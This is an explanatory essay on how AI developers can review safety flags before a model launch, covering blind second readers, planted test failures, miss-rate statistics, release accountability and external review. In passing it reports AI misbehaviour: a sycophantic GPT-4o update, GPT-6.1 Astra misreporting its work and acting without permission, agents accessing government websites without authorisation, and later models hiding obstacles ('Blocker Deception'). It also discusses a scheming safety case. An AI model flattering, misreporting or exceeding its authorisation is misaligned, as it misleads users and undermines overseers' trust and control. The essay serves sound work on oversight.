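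The second reader needs to be independent of the launch as well as unaware of the first verdict. In the earlier model of decision thresholds, a reviewer dismissed 23% of real failures at the lower threshold and 40% at the higher one. Suppose a pending launch causes this shift and two readers' mistakes are otherwise unrelated.

| First reader | Second reader | Real failures that both dismiss |
|---|---|---|
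| No launch pending | No launch pending | 5% |
| Launch pending | No launch pending | 9% |
| Launch pending | Launch pending | 16% |

A second reader helps in every row, but when both readers have a stake in the same launch, the proportion of real failures that get past both triples. The true figures would probably be higher, because some transcripts mislead almost everyone. The developer could take its second readers from a team with no stake in that release, or pay an outside firm a fee that doesn't depend on the verdicts.

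### Settling disagreements without deferring to rank

When two readers disagree, discussing the case can lead them to abandon a correct answer. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) describes an example from the Houston Forensic Science Center, which plants test cases among its real ones. One examiner found a comparison between two bullets inconclusive, while a second called it a match. They looked again together and settled on inconclusive, but the bullets had come from the same gun. The laboratory's firearms manager thought their caution was reasonable because the bullets were badly distorted, and it may have been. In a safety review, though, compromising on "undecided" could remove a real failure from the count.

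Discussion is riskier when the readers differ in rank, especially if one manages the other. It is safer for each reader to record a verdict and the passage that supports it, and for a third reader to judge the transcript without seeing either verdict, as clinical trial committees sometimes do. The third reader should not be chosen for seniority. If the third reader can't decide, the developer should report the flag as undecided.

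The readers can still discuss the case once the verdict is final, and fix any gap it exposed in the policy. If a developer prefers to let readers negotiate the verdict, it can check whether junior readers are deferring to senior ones by also sending a sample of the disputed flags to a blind third reader. If the senior reader nearly always wins the discussion but the third reader sides with the junior one half the time, rank is probably determining the verdicts.

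### Tests disguised as ordinary work

Second readers can show that reviewers disagree, but finding out who is right requires cases with known answers. *A part-declared blind testing program in firearms examination* (Kerkhoff, Stoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a careful attempt to plant such cases. In 2015 and 2016, the Dutch police sent 21 fake cases to the Netherlands Forensic Institute. An officer fired 137 cartridges from 40 pistols, recorded which pistol had fired each one, and damaged some of the casings with salt water or by driving over them to make them look like real evidence.

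The examiners knew that fake cases might arrive, but not when or from where. Eight appeared to come from Caribbean islands, which the examiners didn't suspect as a source. Because St. Maarten pays for the institute's services, the team prepared a signed invoice for the cases supposedly from there.

All 53 of the examiners' conclusions were correct, but the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from zero to 6.8%. The cases were quick comparisons for minor incidents. At least two examiners worked on each, so the result reflects the institute's process, not each person's skill.

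After each case, real or fake, the examiners recorded on a form whether they thought it was a test. They recognised three of the 21 tests and wrongly suspected eight of 779 real cases. All three recognised tests included cartridge cases from several guns of the same type. This is unusual in real crimes but useful in a test, because it gives examiners a chance to declare a false match. Leaving out those tests reduces the total to 39 conclusions and raises the upper end of the interval to about 9%.

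Houston's programme has run for longer. Its quality division, which is separate from the firearms section, builds fake cases and adds about one a month to the section's workload, roughly 5% of the total. Between December 2015 and June 2021, the examiners completed 51 of these fake cases. They never matched items from different guns or ruled out a match between items from the same gun.

They did, however, answer "inconclusive" in 225 of 558 comparisons, and much more often when the items came from different guns (74%) than from the same gun (31%). Houston counts these answers as satisfactory, partly because it deliberately makes many of the cases hard. A developer needs to be stricter about "undecided" answers. If reviewers confirm 20 of 40 planted failures, call 20 undecided and dismiss none, they have made no outright mistake, but a gate that counts only confirmed failures will miss half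 of them. The developer should report the undecided share separately and state how the gate treats it.

### When reviewers recognise the test

Planted cases need to be disguised because people may apply a different standard when they know they are being checked. Houston gives examiners a gift card for spotting a planted case and charges them a dollar for wrongly calling a real case planted. Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* reports that one examiner spotted a fake because the gun smelled too old for the supposed crime.

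Scurich and the laboratory analysed what happened when examiners realised they were being tested. According to Undark, their paper, *The Hawthorne effect in studies of firearm and toolmark examiners* (2025), found that these examiners were 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive", which can't be marked as a false match.

The evidence is thin. Only three of 11 examiners recognised the tests, and Houston set up the programme for quality control, not as an experiment. An item odd enough to look fake may also be harder to judge. Other researchers have objected to how the paper compares Houston's data with national studies, and the journal opened an investigation after complaints. The laboratory's head, Peter Stout, thinks examiners do behave differently when they know an item is a test, but that results from so few people may not apply elsewhere.

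Other assumptions about a test can make people bolder. In the 2023 proficiency test, a commercial supplier sent examiners four bullets to compare with a known gun, which had fired none of them. One was easy to rule out, but 19% of answers on the other three were false matches, compared with an error rate of 1% or less on most of the supplier's tests. Some examiners told AFTE they had assumed at least one bullet must match.

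The error rate also depends on whether inconclusive answers are counted. Of the 840 answers about those three bullets, 161 (19%) were false matches, but about half of the 840 were inconclusive. Among the 433 definite answers, 37% were wrong. A developer should decide how to score inconclusive answers before it sees the results of its own tests.

A safety reviewer who suspects that a transcript is a planted failure has a reason to mark it as a failure, so planted cases that reviewers recognise would make them look better at catching failures than they are. Planting false alarms as well as real failures weakens that incentive, because a reviewer who recognises a planted case still doesn't know the right answer. After each batch, the developer can also ask reviewers which transcripts they thought were planted, and report the results with and without those they identified.

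### Making a planted failure

The hardest part of planting safety failures is being sure of the right answer. A police officer who has fired a gun knows where the cartridge case came from, but people can disagree about whether a transcript violates a written policy. The transcript about the sister's phone would make a poor planted case because careful reviewers could reach different verdicts. The developer could instead use transcripts on which several experts gave the same verdict, working separately and with no launch pending.

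Unanimous cases tend to be easy, however, and motivated dismissal probably happens mostly with ambiguous ones. Scurich and Albright criticise commercial proficiency tests for being too easy, since a test that almost everyone passes can't distinguish good examiners from mediocre ones. A developer can look for failures that are clear once noticed but easy to overlook, such as a long refusal with one usable instruction near the end. It could also include some cases on which most but not all of the experts agreed, and report the results on those separately, because a reviewer who disagrees with the majority may be right.

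Planted answers should resemble the others in the queue. Early versions of the candidate model, saved before its safety training was complete, may be a good source because they are likely to write in a similar style and fail more often. The planted answers should pass through the same grader as the others and have ordinary identification numbers. The Dutch team's experience suggests also checking the mix of answers, because reviewers may recognize a test if a batch has an unusual number of subtle failures.

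Transcripts are better test material than bullets in one respect, because every safety reviewer can judge exactly the same words. The bullets in the 2023 test kits came from the same guns, but a laboratory that bought two kits found that the bullets in one were marked clearly enough for a definite answer and those in the other were not. Differences between examiners' answers could therefore reflect differences between the kits.

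Someone outside the review team has to keep the list of planted cases and remove them before anyone counts the model's failures. That person also needs to hear about urgent reports first, or a planted answer containing weapon instructions could cause a false emergency.

### What four misses in forty can tell a developer

Suppose a developer plants 40 real failures and reviewers dismiss four. The observed miss rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 24%. Reviewers would dismiss four or more only about 2.5% of the time if the true miss rate were 3%, and four or fewer about as rarely if it were 24%. If they dismissed none of the 40, the interval would still extend to about 9%.

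This uncertainty can affect a release decision. If reviewers confirm 18 real failures and miss 10% of them, the flags probably contained about 20. A miss rate of 3% would put the total at about 19, and 24% would put it at about 24. If the release gate allows up to 20 failures, the result depends on which miss rate is correct. The calculation also assumes that the planted failures were as hard to judge as the real ones.

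A larger test gives a narrower range. With 20 misses among 200 planted failures, the interval would be about 6% to 15%. But at Houston's rate of 5%, a queue of 32 flags would include only one or two planted cases, and planting 40 cases would require about 800 real flags. Most developers would have to combine results from several releases or plant a much larger share. A larger share takes more of the reviewers' time and makes the planted cases easier to notice.

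Averaging results across releases can hide the effect the developer is looking for. Reviewers who miss 5% of planted failures in quiet months and 25% before a launch might have an average miss rate of 10% over a year.

### Measuring what a launch does to verdicts

The release-date experiment described earlier works only if reviewers believe a made-up story about the launch. With planted cases, the developer can tell reviewers the truth about the launch. It randomly assigns each planted failure to the queue for a model that is about to launch or the queue for a research model with no release date, then compares how often reviewers confirm the failures in each queue.

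Suppose that reviewers confirm 80% of planted failures when no release is pending, and the developer wants to detect a fall to 60%. It wants an 80% chance of finding a fall that large (80% power), and accepts a 5% chance of seeing a difference when none exists. The number of cases needed in each group is:

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4)]² ÷ (0.8 − 0.6)²

The 0.7 is the average of the two confirmation rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen error rate and power. The result is just over 81, so the developer needs 82 cases in each group, or 164 in total.

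Smaller effects take far more cases to detect. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% takes about 294 cases per group, and a test with 82 per group would detect it less than one time in three. A developer that runs the smaller test and sees no clear difference can't conclude that launches have no effect.

The formula also treats every verdict as independent, but a strict reviewer will be strict about many transcripts. If each reviewer judges ten cases, and differences between reviewers account for a tenth of the variation in verdicts, the number of verdicts needed per group rises from 82 to about 156. Having every reviewer work on both queues avoids much of this increase, because the developer can compare each reviewer's verdicts before a launch with their verdicts at other times.

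Launch queues may also be longer and more rushed, so this version measures the effect of a launch as a whole. To isolate the effect of the date, the developer would have to give reviewers matched batches that differed only in the release information in the cover note. Either version is best run before the developer starts hiding release dates, because running it later would mean revealing them again.

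Planting false alarms would help explain any fall in confirmations. Stricter reviewers would confirm fewer of them, while reviewers who were merely rushing would confirm more. Giving the rushed reviewers extra time would help them more than hiding the date from them.

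## Separating the verdict from the decision to release

Blind readers and planted cases help a developer find out whether a failure is real, but they don't settle whether to release the model anyway. Releasing it is sometimes reasonable, because a filter in the finished product may block the bad answer, or the model already in public use may be worse. Reviewers can judge a transcript against a policy, but executives know more about the safeguards and the consequences of delay, so they should decide whether to release the model and be accountable for that decision.

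### How an accepted risk becomes a false alarm

Suppose a review form offers only "confirm" and "dismiss", and too many confirmations stop the launch. A reviewer reads the transcript about the sister's phone and thinks the answer breaks the policy, but only slightly. The reviewer also knows that the product has a filter for such requests. Holding up a launch over this answer seems absurd, so the reviewer dismisses the flag. The reviewer may be right about the risk, but the company's records now show a false alarm.

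In the earlier release-gate example, the grader raised 32 flags and the limit was 20 failures. Suppose 24 of the flags are real and reviewers consider six of those failures tolerable.

| | One combined verdict | Verdict and decision kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| Failures recorded | 18 | 24 |
| False alarms recorded | 14 | 8 |
| Grader's apparent false-alarm rate | 44% | 25% |
| Result at the gate | Pass | Fail, unless someone accepts the excess |

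The model might ship on the same day in either case, but the combined verdict causes problems later. Engineers who believe that 44% of flags are false may adjust the grader until it stops flagging answers like these six. If the developer also uses the old records to decide how strict reviewers should be, the formula given earlier would raise the reviewers' threshold by more than half a standard deviation. And if somebody removes the filter next year, nobody will know that six failures depended on it. Google DeepMind's sentence about false positives and "not egregious" losses also mixes mistakes with accepted risks.

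Separating the two questions should also take some pressure off reviewers, since a confirmed failure would no longer stop the launch by itself. This is a guess, as none of the experiments described so far tested it. A reviewer who expects that confirming a failure will start an argument with a vice-president still has a reason not to confirm it.

### A sample record

The record below is for the transcript about the sister's phone. All the details are invented.

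| Field | Who fills it in | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Reviewer | Confirmed, confidence 4 of 5. Deciding passage: how long installation takes with the phone unlocked |
| Severity | Reviewer | 2 of 5. General facts, no product named, no steps |
| Decision | Decider | Release without fixing this failure |
| Named decider | Decider | R. Lindqvist, head of product |
| Reason | Decider | The product's filter blocked 46 of 50 similar requests in a test on 3 March |
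| Date for review | Decider | 30 April, or sooner if anyone changes the filter |

The reviewer completes the verdict and severity before the decider opens the record, and the decider can't change them. The decider's reason for the decision has to be about the risk. "The grader is oversensitive" is an argument against the verdict, and a decider who believes it can send the transcript to another reader who hasn't seen the first verdict. The record should then keep both verdicts.

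Severity needs a written scale, agreed before the test. Without one, a reviewer who can no longer call an awkward failure false could still call it trivial. Planted cases can test severity ratings in the same way they test verdicts.

Because the gate counts total failures, the decider also has to sign for the batch as a whole, in this case 24 failures against a limit of 20. A decider asked for 24 separate signatures would probably click through them quickly. The developer could instead require individual decisions for the more severe failures and one decision for the rest.

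Company lawyers may object to a document in which a named executive accepts a known failure, because a court might read it. This is a serious obstacle, since it gives the company a reason to call the failure a "false alarm" instead. Waivers can also become routine. If executives have accepted more than 20 failures at each of the last five launches, a limit of 20 is no longer being enforced. Publishing the number of accepted failures, and how many remained unfixed at their review dates, would at least make that visible.

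### Three decisions at OpenAI

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that proved sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the automated tests had generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But some expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

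OpenAI considered whether to withhold the update based only on the testers' impressions, and chose to launch it. It began a full rollback on 28 April and later described the launch as "the wrong call".

OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so nobody dismissed a sound automated flag in this case. The testers hadn't identified sycophancy either, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI gave good scores more weight than the testers' doubts. A company with no deadline might also have trusted those scores, so the case can't show that a wish to launch influenced the decision.

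OpenAI may have applied uneven standards. It described the testers' doubts as "subjective", but a user's thumbs-up is also an opinion. To learn whether convenience influenced the decision, an outsider would need to know what OpenAI did when its testers liked a model and the scores were poor. The public also knows about this update only because it went wrong. Testers may have had similar doubts about other updates that turned out fine.

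At the time, the OpenAI tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. The company used its tests of deception and hallucination more to track progress than to block launches. After the rollback, it promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even on qualitative evidence and even when user trials looked good.

Seventeen months later, OpenAI did stop a launch over behaviour. Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the company had abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told him that the model had regressed from its predecessor in two areas. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also continued with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services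 when this might be unsafe.

OpenAI's account has come mainly from Jain. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), she said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at completing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour. Beaumont called the decision a delay, while Zeff wrote that OpenAI would work on the safety of future models instead.

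When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.1 Astra, it reported a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-6 Astra did so in 0% of cases, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48%. Any failure would be a regression from 0%, so GPT-6.1 Astra could have regressed on a test like this and still been far safer than GPT-5.6 Sol.

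The cancellation shows that a developer's staff can report unwelcome failures and that the company can act on them even when doing so sets it back. It is weaker evidence that its reviewers judge ambiguous flags evenly, because these failures may have been too clear to explain away.

Launching may not have been the convenient choice either. A week earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. The company's president was due at a White House event on AI the day after the announcement. Releasing a model known to exceed its authorisation would have been embarrassing, so staff may have had a motive to confirm failures. There is no evidence that they wrongly confirmed any, but the cancellation doesn't rule out bias in either direction.

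Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, welcomed the decision in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, but said outsiders need a way to find out how companies make such choices. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, said the published information didn't show how likely this model was to cause harm. A record like the one above would answer Barez's point better than Baronchelli's, because a severity rating doesn't estimate how often a failure will happen.

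In November OpenAI released two later models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, despite another regression in honesty. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests the models failed to mention obstacles to their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the problem in a section called "Blocker Deception".

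Here OpenAI treated the regression as real and released the models anyway. An outsider can disagree with that decision without wondering whether somebody explained the failures away. Without comparable figures for GPT-6.1 Astra, though, it would be hard to judge whether the decision was consistent with the one the company made in September.

### Who may overrule the reviewers

All twelve company safety policies that METR compared in December 2025 included some form of accountability. The largest developers also separated the people who assess the evidence from those who decide. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group made recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate made the decision, and the board could reverse it. Anthropic's 2025 policy gave the final decision to its chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, and let staff report breaches of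 the policy anonymously. Google DeepMind's policy required a governance body to find the safety argument adequate before general release. Companies revise these policies often, so the details may have changed.

These arrangements cover a narrow set of dangers. METR lists the risks in OpenAI's framework as biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. The list doesn't include sycophancy or dishonesty about completed work. A developer could follow such a framework exactly and still have no rule about who may overrule a reviewer's verdict on an ordinary content test.

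California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they review risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model. They must also publish summaries of those assessments and state to what extent outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require the reviewers to be independent of the people who want the launch.

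The law does protect some staff who object. An employee responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, and the developer may not retaliate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. But the law defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A reviewer who complained that a manager had overturned a verdict about monitoring apps would probably not qualify for protection, unless the manager had also broken the company's published framework.

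The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, comes closer to addressing motivated dismissal. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its signs of a healthy attitude to risk include giving the staff who assess systemic risks enough independence to make unbiased assessments, letting people challenge decisions, and not retaliating against those who report risks to the authorities. The code leaves companies to decide how much independence is enough. It covers only systemic risks, and neither it nor the California law addresses whether a reviewer should know the release date.

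### What outside reviewers can check

An outside reviewer has no stake in the launch, but can only judge what the developer provides. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* is a useful test of how much that limit matters. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind had published one arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developer didn't intend.

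The argument was that a scheming model would need both a basic awareness of its own situation and the stealth of a highly skilled human to cause severe harm. Google DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

Six people from a university and two AI governance organisations each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), they praise the clarity of the argument and the decision to publish the tests, but dispute the claim about stealth. In 2024 a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. In 2012 an error in new trading software at the firm Knight Capital sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, which cost the firm more than $460 million. Neither accident required stealth, because the changes had passed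 through ordinary controls.

These examples weaken the claim, since a deliberate fault disguised as a mistake might get through the same controls. But the reviewers had defined severe harm as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties, and Knight Capital's loss was less than half the $1 billion threshold. The reviewers had to write their own definition because the safety case didn't include one.

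Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the team worked largely from published documents. They couldn't tell which employees would use the model, whether the safety case covered the tools and safeguards around the model, or what hazard analysis supported the case. They also couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to deploy the model or had written it only as research. Outsiders working from published documents can therefore find that an argument is weak without knowing whether anyone relied on it.

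More access lets outsiders find different errors. METR noticed the missing answer in Anthropic's staff survey because Anthropic had shown it the questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announced a pilot that places staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce inside the company. The pilot's terms cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

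Researchers interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considered the four groups credible but wrote that the pilot didn't meet chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

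By early December, Apollo was also complaining about its access. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding in the pilot's four months.

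The developer controls what the assessors see, much as hospital staff in some clinical trials control which events a committee sees. In flag review, outsiders could avoid this problem with fairly modest access. They would need a numbered list of every flag and passed answer, the right to choose a random sample from it, and the log of verdicts and decisions. They would still have to trust that the list was complete. The review of Google DeepMind's safety case took about four months of one person's work, so a review like that is more practical annually than for every launch.

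### Appointing an opponent

A developer can also appoint someone inside the company to argue that a dismissed failure is real and to find facts that a hopeful reviewer overlooked. For the transcript about the sister's phone, this person would point to the sentence about how long installation takes. A reader who hadn't judged the flag before would then see that argument alongside the reason for dismissal and give a new verdict.

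The opponent could win just by being persuasive. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 369 people, who each read one debate about a detective story. Two AI models accused different suspects, one guilty and one innocent, using only facts from the story. In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known weakness in human judgement. The rewritten speeches used more jargon, ran longer, included logical fallacies or relied on whatever that side had mentioned first.

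These tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was accusing the real culprit. The estimates for the four tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but the study was too small to establish an effect for any one of them. Ordinary rhetoric may also have a smaller effect, because Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one AI judge. The participants were online recruits, and trained safety reviewers might be harder to sway.

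If an effect of that size carried over, an opponent who used such tricks on twelve dismissed flags would change about one verdict through style alone. That could decide a close result at the gate. The developer can reduce the risk by limiting both arguments to the same short length, requiring each to quote the transcript, and varying which comes first. It can also plant some false alarms to see how often the opponent persuades a reader to confirm a flag on a harmless answer.

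The opponent should also challenge some confirmed flags, for the same reason that second readers should receive some. Colleagues may stop taking an opponent seriously if they know that person must always disagree, which is a reason to rotate the job and assign it only when the harm is severe or two readers disagreed.

### What the extra checks cost

Engineers waiting for a launch will object that all this takes too long, so the table estimates the work for 100 flags from the candidate model and its predecessor, reviewed in one queue. The times are assumptions for short transcripts. The estimate for the opponent includes ten minutes to write each argument and 15 minutes for a fresh reader to weigh it, the time Liu and colleagues expected participants to need for a whole session.

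| Task | Items | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| First verdict on each flag | 100 | 5 | 8.3 |
| Passed answers mixed into the queue | 100 | 2 | 3.3 |
| Grader's reasons and known faults | 100 | 2 | 3.3 |
| Planted cases | 20 | 5 | 1.7 |
| Blind second reading | 40 | 5 | 3.3 |
| Third reading after disagreements | 10 | 6 | 1.0 |
| Appointed opponent and fresh reader | 12 | 25 | 5.0 |
| Case manager's preparation and records | | | 4.0 |
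| Release meeting of three people | 3 | 60 | 3.0 |
| **Total** | | | **33** |

The full process takes about four times as long as reading each flag once, but if four people share the first readings, it should fit into two working days. OpenAI spent about five days rolling out, monitoring and withdrawing the GPT-4o update, although more careful reading of flags wouldn't have caught a fault that no test covered. Developers also accept delays when they think the danger justifies them. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety tests after finding that the model's hacking ability might reach the "critical" level in OpenAI's framework.

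The estimate is much too low for models that work as agents, whose transcripts may record hours of actions. If a full reading took half an hour, the first verdicts, planted cases and second readings alone would take 80 hours. A developer would then have to divide the work among more people, sample the less serious flags, or use an AI model to find the relevant passages. The last option brings back the risk that the reviewer sees only what a program selected.

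Some releases can't wait even two days, for instance when the new model fixes a security hole that attackers are already using. If the verdict is separate from the decision to release, an executive can release the model at once and record the unread flags as "undecided", with the security hole as the reason and a review date three days away. The developer can keep the previous model ready while the reviewers finish at their normal pace, in case the reviewers confirm something serious.
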